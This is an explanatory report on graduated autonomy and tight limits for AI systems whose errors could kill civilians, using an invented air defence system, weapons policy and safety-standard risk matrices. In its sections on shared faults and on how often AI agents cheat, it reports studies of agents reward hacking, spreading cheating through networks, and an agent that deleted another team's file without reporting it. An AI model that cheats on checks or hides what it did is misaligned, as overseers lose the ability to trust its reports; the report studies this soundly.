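# Limiting the autonomy of AI systems whose errors could kill civilians

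## What graduated autonomy and tight limits mean

Graduated autonomy means that the people responsible for an AI system grant it independence in steps, each of which depends on evidence and can be reversed. Tight limits allow a system to do little without a human decision, because its errors could be grave. Both ideas matter most where an error could kill civilians. That covers weapons and the software that finds their targets, driverless vehicles, and programs that prescribe drugs, fly aircraft, or run power and water networks. Somebody has to set the limits for each of these, often before anyone knows how frequently the system goes wrong. Others, such as a regulator, a court, or a city council, may then have to judge whether the limits are good enough.

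### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy here means independence of action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same concept. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the ability to run without human intervention.

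*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment, not consciousness or free will. It distinguishes a program that answers a question and stops from one that chooses a step, takes it, checks the result and continues without anyone approving each stage. The second kind has many more chances to turn a single instruction into a series of actions with consequences.

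Capability is what a system could do without restrictions, and permission is what it is allowed to do. People easily confuse the two, partly because familiar scales, such as the levels for driverless cars, mix them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by comparing AI systems to employees. An employee may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's approval first, or may have authority over only a small part of it. In this scheme, capability limits how much freedom an organisation could sensibly grant, and a separate decision about risk determines how much it does grant. A very capable system may therefore be allowed to do very little, while a fairly limited one may get a good deal of freedom within a narrow task.

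Military engineers also distinguish a system's autonomy from its skill. The US Department of Defense's safety guide for unmanned systems (DoD, 2021) defines "fully autonomous" as a mode in which the system has permission to perform all its designed functions without further human intervention. An operator may be able to switch the same vehicle to a more supervised mode mid-mission without making it any less skilful.

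Reliability is how consistently a system gets things right in the conditions where it is used, which a high score on a test of ability does not establish. Reach is the range of things the system can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculation unsupervised, with access only to a calculator. It is highly autonomous but could hardly hurt anyone. The same autonomy would be dangerous if the agent controlled a valve or a gun, which is why *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter treatment for systems in defence, aviation and infrastructure control than for general-purpose systems of equal capability.

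Most of this vocabulary comes from people who write about office software. Zheng and colleagues work at ExxonMobil, and their worked example is a data engineering agent. The separation of ability from permission carries over easily to lethal systems. Their more optimistic expectations may not, because safety at the middle of their scale depends heavily on being able to undo mistakes, and a death is the extreme case of a mistake that nobody can undo. They acknowledge that a programmer can roll back a bad change to a code repository, but nobody can roll back a bad command to a chemical plant.

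### Where the human stands

Researchers have devised many scales of autonomy, and the choice of scale should be considered together with which decisions a system may make alone. For most purposes, distinguishing three roles for the human is enough.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. For example, a program may draft a prescription, but a doctor must sign it before it goes to the pharmacy.

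With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a driverless shuttle follows its route while an attendant on board keeps a hand near the stop button.

When the human is outside the loop, no one approves the system's actions or can intervene in time. A drone that has lost its radio link and picks its own target operates this way until it strikes.

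A human "in the loop" differs from a human "on the loop" in what happens when the person does nothing. The DoD safety guide describes a checkpoint at which an operator can review what the system is about to do. In semi-autonomous mode (in the loop) the system waits there for approval, while in supervised mode (on the loop) it goes ahead unless the operator intercedes. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or away from the desk, the supervised system therefore fires and the semi-autonomous one does not.

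To be on the loop, a person must also be able to intervene in time. An attendant who needs two seconds to react does not meet this condition in a shuttle that has half a second to brake, even if their formal role is to supervise it.

US weapons policy uses the same positions under other names. The main document, DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself towards a target that a person selected. According to the primer, these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on the weapon's sophistication. An advanced missile may count as semi-autonomous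 and a crude drone as autonomous.

Under the directive, a target is "selected" only if the operator has chosen it individually or as part of a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. Choosing a model of aircraft and leaving the weapon to find examples of it does not qualify.

People use these terms inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service uses "autonomous" for weapons with a human outside the loop and contrasts them with supervised weapons, while the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, published a complaint that people routinely conflate the labels and that this could lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. The wording above is from the directive's 2023 version and may change. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump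 ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. The later sections use the directive's broader definition, so a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even when someone is standing by to switch it off.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon by its user's role. The person who activates it does not choose, or know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A person always decides to switch the weapon on, but the ICRC's definition makes clear, as the American wording may not, that this decision is no substitute for a decision about each target.

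### Error, misuse and intended harm

From here on, this report deals with error, meaning harm that the people responsible for a system did not intend. Misuse is a separate problem, in which someone uses a system for a purpose it should not serve, in the worst case intending to kill. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also lists misuse and malfunction separately, and reports that incidents of both are growing.

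Accidental and deliberate attacks on civilians need different remedies. Keeping a human in the loop is a sensible precaution against a machine that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but it does nothing to stop a commander who wants to hit the bus and has the power to approve the strike.

Arguments about autonomous weapons often mix concerns about error with concerns about misuse, so it helps to ask which one an objection rests on. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to the company's models, part of his stated reason was that frontier AI is not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He allowed in the same statement that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, so this objection from error would weaken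 as reliability improved, while an objection from misuse would not.

If an enemy jams a weapon's sensors, feeds it false signals or sets out decoys, and the weapon then kills the wrong people, that counts as an error in this report. The enemy interfered deliberately, but the weapon's operators did not intend those deaths. DoD also counts such interference as "failure" in Directive 3000.09, alongside coding mistakes, malfunctions and human error.

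In the other case, a commander foresees that a strike on a lawful target will kill some civilians and orders it anyway, within the law of war. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers civilian losses only when they exceed what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Deaths within those bounds raise moral questions, but they are not errors of the system, and limiting its autonomy would not prevent them.

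Errors that kill look quite different from one field to another:

- A weapon can take a civilian vehicle for a military one and fire on it, and targeting software can put the same vehicle on a list that a tired officer approves.
- A driverless car can fail to recognise a person who is pushing a bicycle across a dark road.
- A prescribing program can overlook an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The victim is then the patient, who is no bystander in the usual sense but is just as badly placed to catch the mistake.
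- Flight software that trusts a faulty sensor can push an airliner's nose down.
- A program that balances a power grid can cut off a district where people depend on electric ventilators.

Targeting software belongs on the list even though a person makes the final decision, because an error in its output can still lead to a death if the person deciding has no time or no grounds to doubt it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) treats such decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, which makes sense for legal purposes.

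Of these fields, weapons are the one where the public warnings are loudest. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August on a joint call for new rules by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. Its report included the warning that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield and in a wider range of environments, with a greater risk to civilians as a result. (The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 comes up under limits of place, time and target.)

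### The leash and how it lengthens

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a "leash" that requires an AI to ask a human for approval before any consequential action. The person must understand the reasons for the action, its drawbacks and its benefits, rather than just click "okay", and the AI might even have to set a short quiz to make sure. Schulman admits that "leash" is slightly the wrong word, because the model itself enforces the restriction. This is a serious problem where lives are at stake, because a model that has misread the situation may also misjudge whether its next action is consequential, and then it will not ask.

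"Short leash" therefore has a wider meaning here and includes limits that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. The most familiar form is a requirement for human approval. Another is an operating boundary, the limits of place, time, target or task within which a system may act by itself. A third is an automatic guard, a simple and separately verified mechanism that blocks or overrides the AI when it leaves those limits. A system may be subject to all three at once.

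Tight limits allow a system to do little on its own at a given time. Graduated autonomy is a process for loosening or tightening those limits based on evidence. A learner driver with an instructor in the next seat is under tight limits, while the rules for moving from a learner's permit to a full licence, and for a court to take that licence away, are a form of graduated autonomy. Limits can be tight without being graduated. For example, a permanent rule that no weapon may fire without an officer's approval is very tight, but no amount of evidence would loosen it. Under graduated autonomy, a system that has passed every stage may have quite loose limits, as long as someone can still tighten them.

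*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the more precise versions of the idea. Its agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it may work alone on one task and have to submit drafts on another. To move up a tier, it needs both a record of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation. It loses the tier automatically when quality drops. This asymmetry is the part most worth borrowing for dangerous systems, since delay in granting autonomy usually does less harm than delay in withdrawing it. The evidence for the scheme as a whole is thin. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, the company whose approach it is, and their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per test condition. It covered professional advice in text, where a mistake means that someone has to make a correction.

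### An invented air defence system

The later sections use the same invented example and figures. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

An air defence system stands near a city with a busy airport. Each object its radar follows in the air is called a track. In a year, the system records 100,000 tracks from civil aircraft and 100 from hostile drones. Shooting at a civil aircraft by mistake kills 100 people on average, while letting a drone through kills one.

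| What the radar sees | Tracks per year | Possible error | Deaths per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | 100,000 | The system shoots it down | 100 |
| Hostile drone | 100 | The system lets it through | 1 |

The last column gives the severity of each error, meaning how bad the outcome is, whatever its probability. The tracks per year give the exposure, meaning how many chances the system has to make that error.

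The software may be superb at telling an airliner from a drone, but that capability doesn't determine whether the system may fire. With an officer in the loop, the system marks a track as hostile and holds fire until the officer approves. With the officer on the loop, it warns the officer and fires unless the officer stops it. With the officer outside the loop, it fires, and the officer finds out afterwards. Mistaking an airliner with a dead transponder for a drone would be an error, and so would firing in response to an enemy's false radar signals. An officer who deliberately ordered a shot at an airliner would be misusing the system, which this example doesn't cover.

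It also leaves out much else, including falling debris and the chance that a drone hits a hospital or a fuel depot. A real authority would have to use its own numbers, but the invented ones preserve an imbalance that makes the real problem hard. There are a thousand civil tracks for every drone, and each wrong shot is a hundred times as deadly as a missed drone. With no defence, the drones would kill about 100 people a year, so a system that stopped every drone but shot down one airliner that year would save no lives on balance.

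## Setting the error rate that can be tolerated

An authority that wants to let the hypothetical air defence system fire without an officer's approval must decide how much less often than once a year the system may fire on an airliner by mistake. This decision sets the tolerable error rate, which is the highest probability of a lethal error per occasion that the authority will accept.

The case for strict rates and tight limits starts from severity. It has four premises:

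- The harm to expect from a system rises with the number of people each error kills.
- Nobody can undo a death, so nobody may discover the error rate by letting the system make its errors on people.
- Copies of a system share its faults and can repeat one error in many places before anyone reacts.
- Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate in advance.

If these premises are true, a system that could kill many people should begin with little autonomy, however well it performs on average. Each premise is true, but with a qualification that affects what the limits should be.

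### Expected deaths

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the risk of an autonomous system as the probability that it stops behaving as its operator intends, together with the consequences when it does. With numbers, this becomes a multiplication:

expected deaths per year = exposure × error rate × deaths per error

"Expected" means the long-run average, so a value of 0.01 stands for one death per century. Suppose the authority near the city will accept that much from wrong shots at civil aircraft. Dividing by the exposure and the deaths per error gives the tolerable error rate:

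0.01 / (100,000 × 100) = 0.000000001

That is one wrong shot per billion civil tracks. The same multiplication shows what looser rates would mean.

| Wrong shots per civil track | Airliners shot down | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 a year | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 a year | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 years | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.01 |

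A supplier could truthfully advertise the system in the top row as 99% accurate on civil aircraft.

The tolerable error rate depends on the number of aircraft as well as the severity of an error. At a remote base with only 100 civil aircraft a year, the authority could accept one wrong shot per million tracks, a thousand times the rate near the city, even with the same missile and the same airliner. If every aircraft near the city carried two people instead of a hundred, the authority could accept one wrong shot per 20 million tracks there.

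Authorities still have a practical reason to begin with severity. Before a system enters service, they can count the seats in an airliner and the flights in a day, but they cannot look up the system's error rate. Limits set in advance therefore have to rely on known factors.

### Learning without deaths

Releasing a weapon system and repairing it after it fails is not an acceptable way to measure how often it fires wrongly, because each error counted would be an airliner shot down. Software companies commonly use this method, which works when a failure wastes someone's afternoon.

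The premise about irreversible harm is too strong if taken literally, though. The aviation industry learned a great deal from crashes, and the US military also expects to learn from accidents after a system enters service. Gill's briefing on the military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), explains that mishap reports may show a known hazard to be more or less severe than people had thought, and that someone must then formally accept the revised risk.

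Because deaths are irreversible, a plan for limiting autonomy should not rely on them for evidence of the system's errors. The system can still be tested on simulated airliners, and in a trial period in which it marks targets while an officer decides, so that its errors are recorded without killing anyone. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for tight limits at the start, but not for keeping them permanently.

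Evidence from operating without errors accumulates slowly, however. The system near the city would take 10,000 years to meet a billion civil tracks, so its operators will never observe the rate they are supposed to guarantee. They could not conclude from a first year without a wrong shot that the error rate is one in a billion, because they would probably also see no wrong shots that year at one in 200,000, a rate that kills 50 people a year on average. (The section on extending autonomy in stages discusses how many clean trials it takes to support a claim.)

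The error rates of human crews are uncertain too. No navy has shown that its officers misjudge fewer than one airliner in a billion. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Doubt about a machine's error rate is a reason to prefer a human only if people know the human's error rate better or can contain the human's mistakes more easily.

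### Copies that fail together

Scharre argues for keeping a person in the loop mainly because a person can contain a failure. Scharre grants that people make mistakes and that semi-autonomous weapons fail too. But the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon who notices something wrong can withhold the next approval, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon carries on, in the extreme case until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system can do before someone corrects it. This harm depends on how hazardous the task and surroundings are and on how long the failure goes uncorrected.

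In the invented example, about 11 civil aircraft pass the radar every hour. Suppose a software update makes the system classify all of them as hostile, and the crew need an hour to understand what is happening and shut it down. With enough missiles, the system could shoot down 11 airliners and kill 1,100 people. A limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year would allow such a fault only once in 110,000 years. If the crew needed five minutes, the system could shoot down about one airliner, and the authority could accept the fault once in 10,000 years. Cutting the reaction time from an hour to five minutes therefore reduces expected deaths about as much as making the fault 11 times rarer.

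Suppose that ten cities buy the system and all install the update on the same night. Scharre warns that a fault shared by every weapon of one type could make large numbers of them fail at once. If each of the ten systems shoots down one airliner carrying 100 people every 10,000 years on average, together they cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, whether or not their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, 100 people die about once in 1,000 years. If the systems always fail together, 1,000 people die in one night about once in 10,000 years. Few governments would be indifferent between these two cases, but an authority that looked only at expected deaths would treat them as equal.

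Shared faults also undermine combining two checks, the usual way to reach very low error rates. Suppose two programs must both call a track hostile before the system fires, and each wrongly does so for about one airliner in 32,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same airliner once in a billion tracks. But if 1% of their errors have a common cause, such as the same training data or the same faulty radar feed, both will fail together about once in 3 million tracks, which is some 300 times too often.

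Research on groups of AI agents gives another reason to doubt that errors are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejection by an AI reviewer gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

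These agents were imitating a shortcut they had seen, which a faulty target classifier would not do. The result is more relevant to how error rates are measured. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time once they had seen a teammate do it. If weapons exchange tracks or messages, testing one unit by itself may be a poor way to estimate the network's error rate.

Using identical copies also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault in one can repair all of them, which nobody can do with ten thousand drivers or gunners. People can also fail together, for example when they all rely on the same false intelligence report. Shared faults are therefore a weak argument for banning autonomous systems outright. They are a better argument for limiting how much the copies may do before a person sees the result, and for not updating every unit on the same night.

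### The military's severity categories

Several established fields have had to decide how rare a lethal failure must be. The US Department of Defense sets out its method in MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers assign each possible mishap to one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, then look up the resulting risk level in a matrix.

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of more than $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, for example, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" injuries cost at least one working day, and "negligible" ones cost less. Gill reproduces the matrix:

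| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The sixth level, "eliminated", is for a hazard that engineers have removed altogether, and no amount of training or warning can earn it. A mishap that could kill therefore never rates as low risk while it remains possible. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the users has to concur. (A separate scale in the standard rates how much control the software has, which bears on what it may decide alone.)

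For an air defence system the matrix has two weaknesses. Its top severity category begins at a single death, so a mishap that kills one mechanic falls into the same column as one that kills everyone on an airliner. The unit of probability can also mislead, because "improbable" generally means less than one in a million over the life of the equipment, not per decision. If the invented system serves for 20 years, it will process 2 million civil tracks. At one wrong shot per billion tracks, the chance that it ever shoots down an airliner is one in 500. The example scale in the standard's appendix classes that as "occasional", which makes the risk high.

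The standard was also slow to address civilians near a weapon explicitly. Under the 2012 version, engineers already had to consider effects on the public, but the department did not add a definition of civilian harm or make its mitigation part of the requirements until September 2023, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). Under the plan behind that change, safety reviews were to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch.

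### Aviation's one in a billion

Civil aviation sets a maximum failure rate for each class of severity. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked manufacturers for a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for a new class of vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure once in a thousand flight hours and, in the most demanding category, a catastrophic failure once in a billion. For airliners, the limits for the two classes in between are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, so each step up in severity cuts the permitted rate a hundredfold.

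A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, according to the training firm Sassofia (2023). Such a failure is paired with the probability term "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024) explains as a failure that nobody expects in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. A rate of one in a billion per flight hour is consistent with that definition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so at that rate the chance of a given catastrophic failure in the fleet is about 6%.

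Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. They estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and allotted each an equal share of that rate. Each failure must therefore occur fewer than 0.01 times in 10 million flight hours, which is less than one in a billion per hour, according to the mathematics site MathPages.

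One in a billion is therefore the limit for each kind of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is about a hundred times higher. For the hypothetical air defence system, one in a billion is the limit for all wrong shots combined. If its engineers identify a hundred ways it might mistake an airliner for a drone and divide that limit equally among them, the limit for each is one in 100 billion. A supplier who adopts aviation's figure without its method of accounting for separate kinds of failure could offer a much more dangerous system that appears to meet the same standard.

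### Limits on what the public must bear

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed that industry should not expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, or any worker to one above one in 1,000. HSE regards a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between that level and the upper limit is only tolerable, meaning that people put up with it for the sake of some benefit. Whoever creates it must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

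Under a further HSE criterion for disasters, an accident that kills 50 or more people at once should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any single major industrial site. Regulators often extend such a criterion into a curve that shows, for each number of deaths, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. On the simplest curve, the tolerable frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The Netherlands long used a steeper curve for industrial sites, on which the frequency fell a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, and accidents that killed 100 or more people were supposed to occur less than once in 10 million years.

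The two slopes differ in how much weight they give to large accidents. Under the gentler slope, a crash that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each, while under the steeper slope it counts as considerably worse, perhaps because a disaster overwhelms hospitals and destroys trust in whoever permitted it. Critics of the steeper slope reply that each victim loses as much either way. The expected-deaths formula also counts every death equally, so an authority that wants to give disasters extra weight has to add it separately.

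Applied to the invented system, these yardsticks give very different answers:

| Yardstick | Limit | Highest tolerable rate of wrong shots |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million tracks, for someone who flies past 100 times a year |
| HSE, accidents killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 500 million tracks |
| Aviation, one catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | 1 in 2 billion tracks, if each aircraft is in range for half an hour |
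| Dutch curve, accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in a trillion tracks |

The limit for individuals is the wrong one for this system. It would let the system shoot down an airliner every ten years, because the risk is spread over millions of passengers and each one's share is small. The criteria for disasters would not allow this. The budget of 0.01 expected deaths a year, chosen for easy arithmetic, happens to lie on the gentler curve through HSE's point. That curve allows an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years.

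None of these bodies had weapons in mind, and a city under nightly attack might reasonably accept more risk than a city at peace. Choosing the standard is a political decision, and it can change the tolerable error rate by a factor of a million. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts on advanced AI, makes the same point about commercial models. It observes that, without regulation, the companies that build them decide how much risk society accepts, and it suggests surveying the affected population as one starting point for a fairer process.

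### How often AI agents cheat

No one has published a wrong-shot rate for a general-purpose AI model, but there are figures for cheating, another kind of misconduct. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

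The lowest of these error rates, 0.8%, is eight million times as high as one in a billion. An air defence system that wrongly fired at 0.8% of 100,000 civil aircraft a year would shoot down 800 of them.

But cheating on a task differs from a lethal error in both cause and consequence. In one test run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent could see what it was deleting and took a shortcut, and the deletion killed nobody. A system that mistakes an airliner for a drone has misread the evidence, and it might do so while following its instructions perfectly. Cheating also requires a loophole, so its frequency depends on how many loopholes a task offers.

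A separate collection of user complaints shows that misconduct and severity are only weakly connected. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the data can't give an error rate. Estimating expected deaths requires an error rate, severity and exposure. The complaints record only severity, and Gray Swan's error rate doesn't cover lethal severity.

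The cheating figures are still somewhat relevant to dangerous systems. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning for higher-stakes settings. Faisal mentions supporting research by Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. By analogy, developers who train targeting software on a score should worry that it has learned to earn the score instead of telling drones from airliners.

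The tests also show how coarse such measurements are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A method this imprecise cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

### When no estimate holds

A critic may say that one in a billion is false precision wherever there is an enemy. A hydraulic pump fails by accident, whereas an enemy may discover a flight pattern or a false signal that makes the system mistake airliners for drones almost every time. The error rate then depends on how often the enemy uses the trick. Aviation's figures don't account for this problem. Sassofia's glossary for aircraft safety assessments does not include sabotage among the outside events that engineers must consider.

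A new environment can also make a measured error rate unreliable, even if no one intends it to. A rate that engineers measured in peacetime traffic may not hold in wartime, when airlines divert flights, pilots turn off transponders and unfamiliar aircraft arrive with aid. Scharre calls automated systems brittle because they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly in conditions their designers didn't foresee. A complex system has too many possible interactions for anyone to test them all.

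Given this objection, no one can claim to have proved an error rate of one in a billion for a weapon in combat. Authorities need not give up on limits, though, because the fields that invented these numbers also have rules for cases where the numbers can't be used. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting from the usual probability analysis. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer argues that the failure is very rare.

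Caputo and colleagues propose a similar sequence of fallbacks for advanced AI. Where modelling is possible, risk managers should estimate the probability and severity of the risk. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, they should use a set of representative scenarios and decide in advance what each would require. If they cannot develop scenarios either, they should set limits based on what the system can do.

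Such a limit could require the air defence system to hold fire after one shot until an officer has looked at the result. Setting this limit requires no estimate of the error rate. An enemy who can fool the system at will could still make it shoot down one airliner, but not eleven.

Qualitative limits also have a weakness, because people can interpret the wording loosely. Two engineers may both call a failure "remote" while meaning probabilities that differ a hundredfold. Limits based on a model's abilities are no safer if the tests miss some of those abilities, and Caputo and colleagues warn that such tests show only the least a model can do.

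The arithmetic is therefore still worth doing, even when the result could be wrong by more than a factor of a thousand. A rough estimate can justify refusing permission even when it is far too uncertain to justify granting it. If a supplier's best figure, from quiet peacetime trials, is one wrong shot per million civil tracks, the authority can expect ten deaths a year even without enemy interference, and that is enough information to justify keeping the officer in the loop.

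## Choosing which decisions the system may take alone

The authority has to decide function by function what the air defence system may do alone. Besides firing, the system follows aircraft on radar, compares each track with flight plans, warns the crew, ranks threats and aims a launcher. The instruction "keep the officer in the loop" is too vague because it leaves unclear which of these steps need approval. An officer who had to approve all of them would have no time to think about the shots.

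### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper recommends that they first consider how the automation would affect the performance of the people who work with it, then its reliability and the harm a wrong outcome could cause. When a wrong outcome could kill a hundred people, designers should consider that harm first.

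Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-step scale to describe the degree of automation. It derives from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
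| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A human is in the loop up to step 5, on the loop at step 6, and outside the loop from step 7 onward. These last steps differ only in what the human finds out afterwards.

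The same software can be safe in one function and disastrous in another. Suppose an air defence system tracks 100,000 civil aircraft a year and its classifier wrongly marks one in 1,000 as hostile. If a hostile classification only triggers a warning to the crew, they get 100 false alarms a year and nobody dies. If it fires a missile, the system shoots down 100 airliners a year and, with 100 people aboard each, kills 10,000.

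Automating information functions can still cause harm. A highly automated display may hide tracks that the software classifies as unimportant. Even if the officer must approve every shot, they won't get to decide whether to fire at a drone that the software has filtered out.

Speed is also the usual argument for automating the decision to fire. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from 2003, requires designers to keep the user in command and to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing the user's involvement. It also advises against letting automation veto users' actions with no way for them to override it, except where users have too little time to decide.

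A weapon's supplier could interpret an exception for lack of time very broadly, so the authority should calculate how much time an officer would have to decide. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than three minutes to cover ten kilometres, while a missile at 1,000 metres per second needs ten seconds. An officer may have time to approve shots at drones but not at missiles, so permission for the system to fire alone at missiles need not extend to drones.

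### The US military's software matrix

A lethal error rate is hard to estimate before a system enters service. Engineers often have failure records for a pump or a valve, but software is usually written for one application and has no comparable history. For software, the Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, therefore replaces the probability of failure with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware.

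Engineers start from a hazard and the severity of the accident it could cause. They identify the software functions that could contribute to it and place each function in one of five control categories:

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and no person or other mechanism can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers a display that requires an operator to take a predetermined action immediately to prevent an accident.
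3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues a command that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. In either case, there must be several independent safeguards against each hazard.
4. **Influential.** The software supplies safety-related information to an operator, but preventing an accident does not depend on the operator's response.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

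The engineers then look up the function's "software criticality index" in this matrix, reproduced from the 2012 issue of the standard:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

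The index determines how thoroughly they must examine the software, and what risk they must record if they skip any of the work:

| Index | What engineers must analyse | What they must test | Risk recorded if work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
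| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Any error that could kill someone belongs in the "catastrophic" column. In that column, autonomous and semi-autonomous software have the same index, so a supplier cannot reduce the testing by having a person supervise the system (on the loop). Requiring a person to approve the system's actions (in the loop) removes only the need to analyze the code, and only if the independent safeguards exist.

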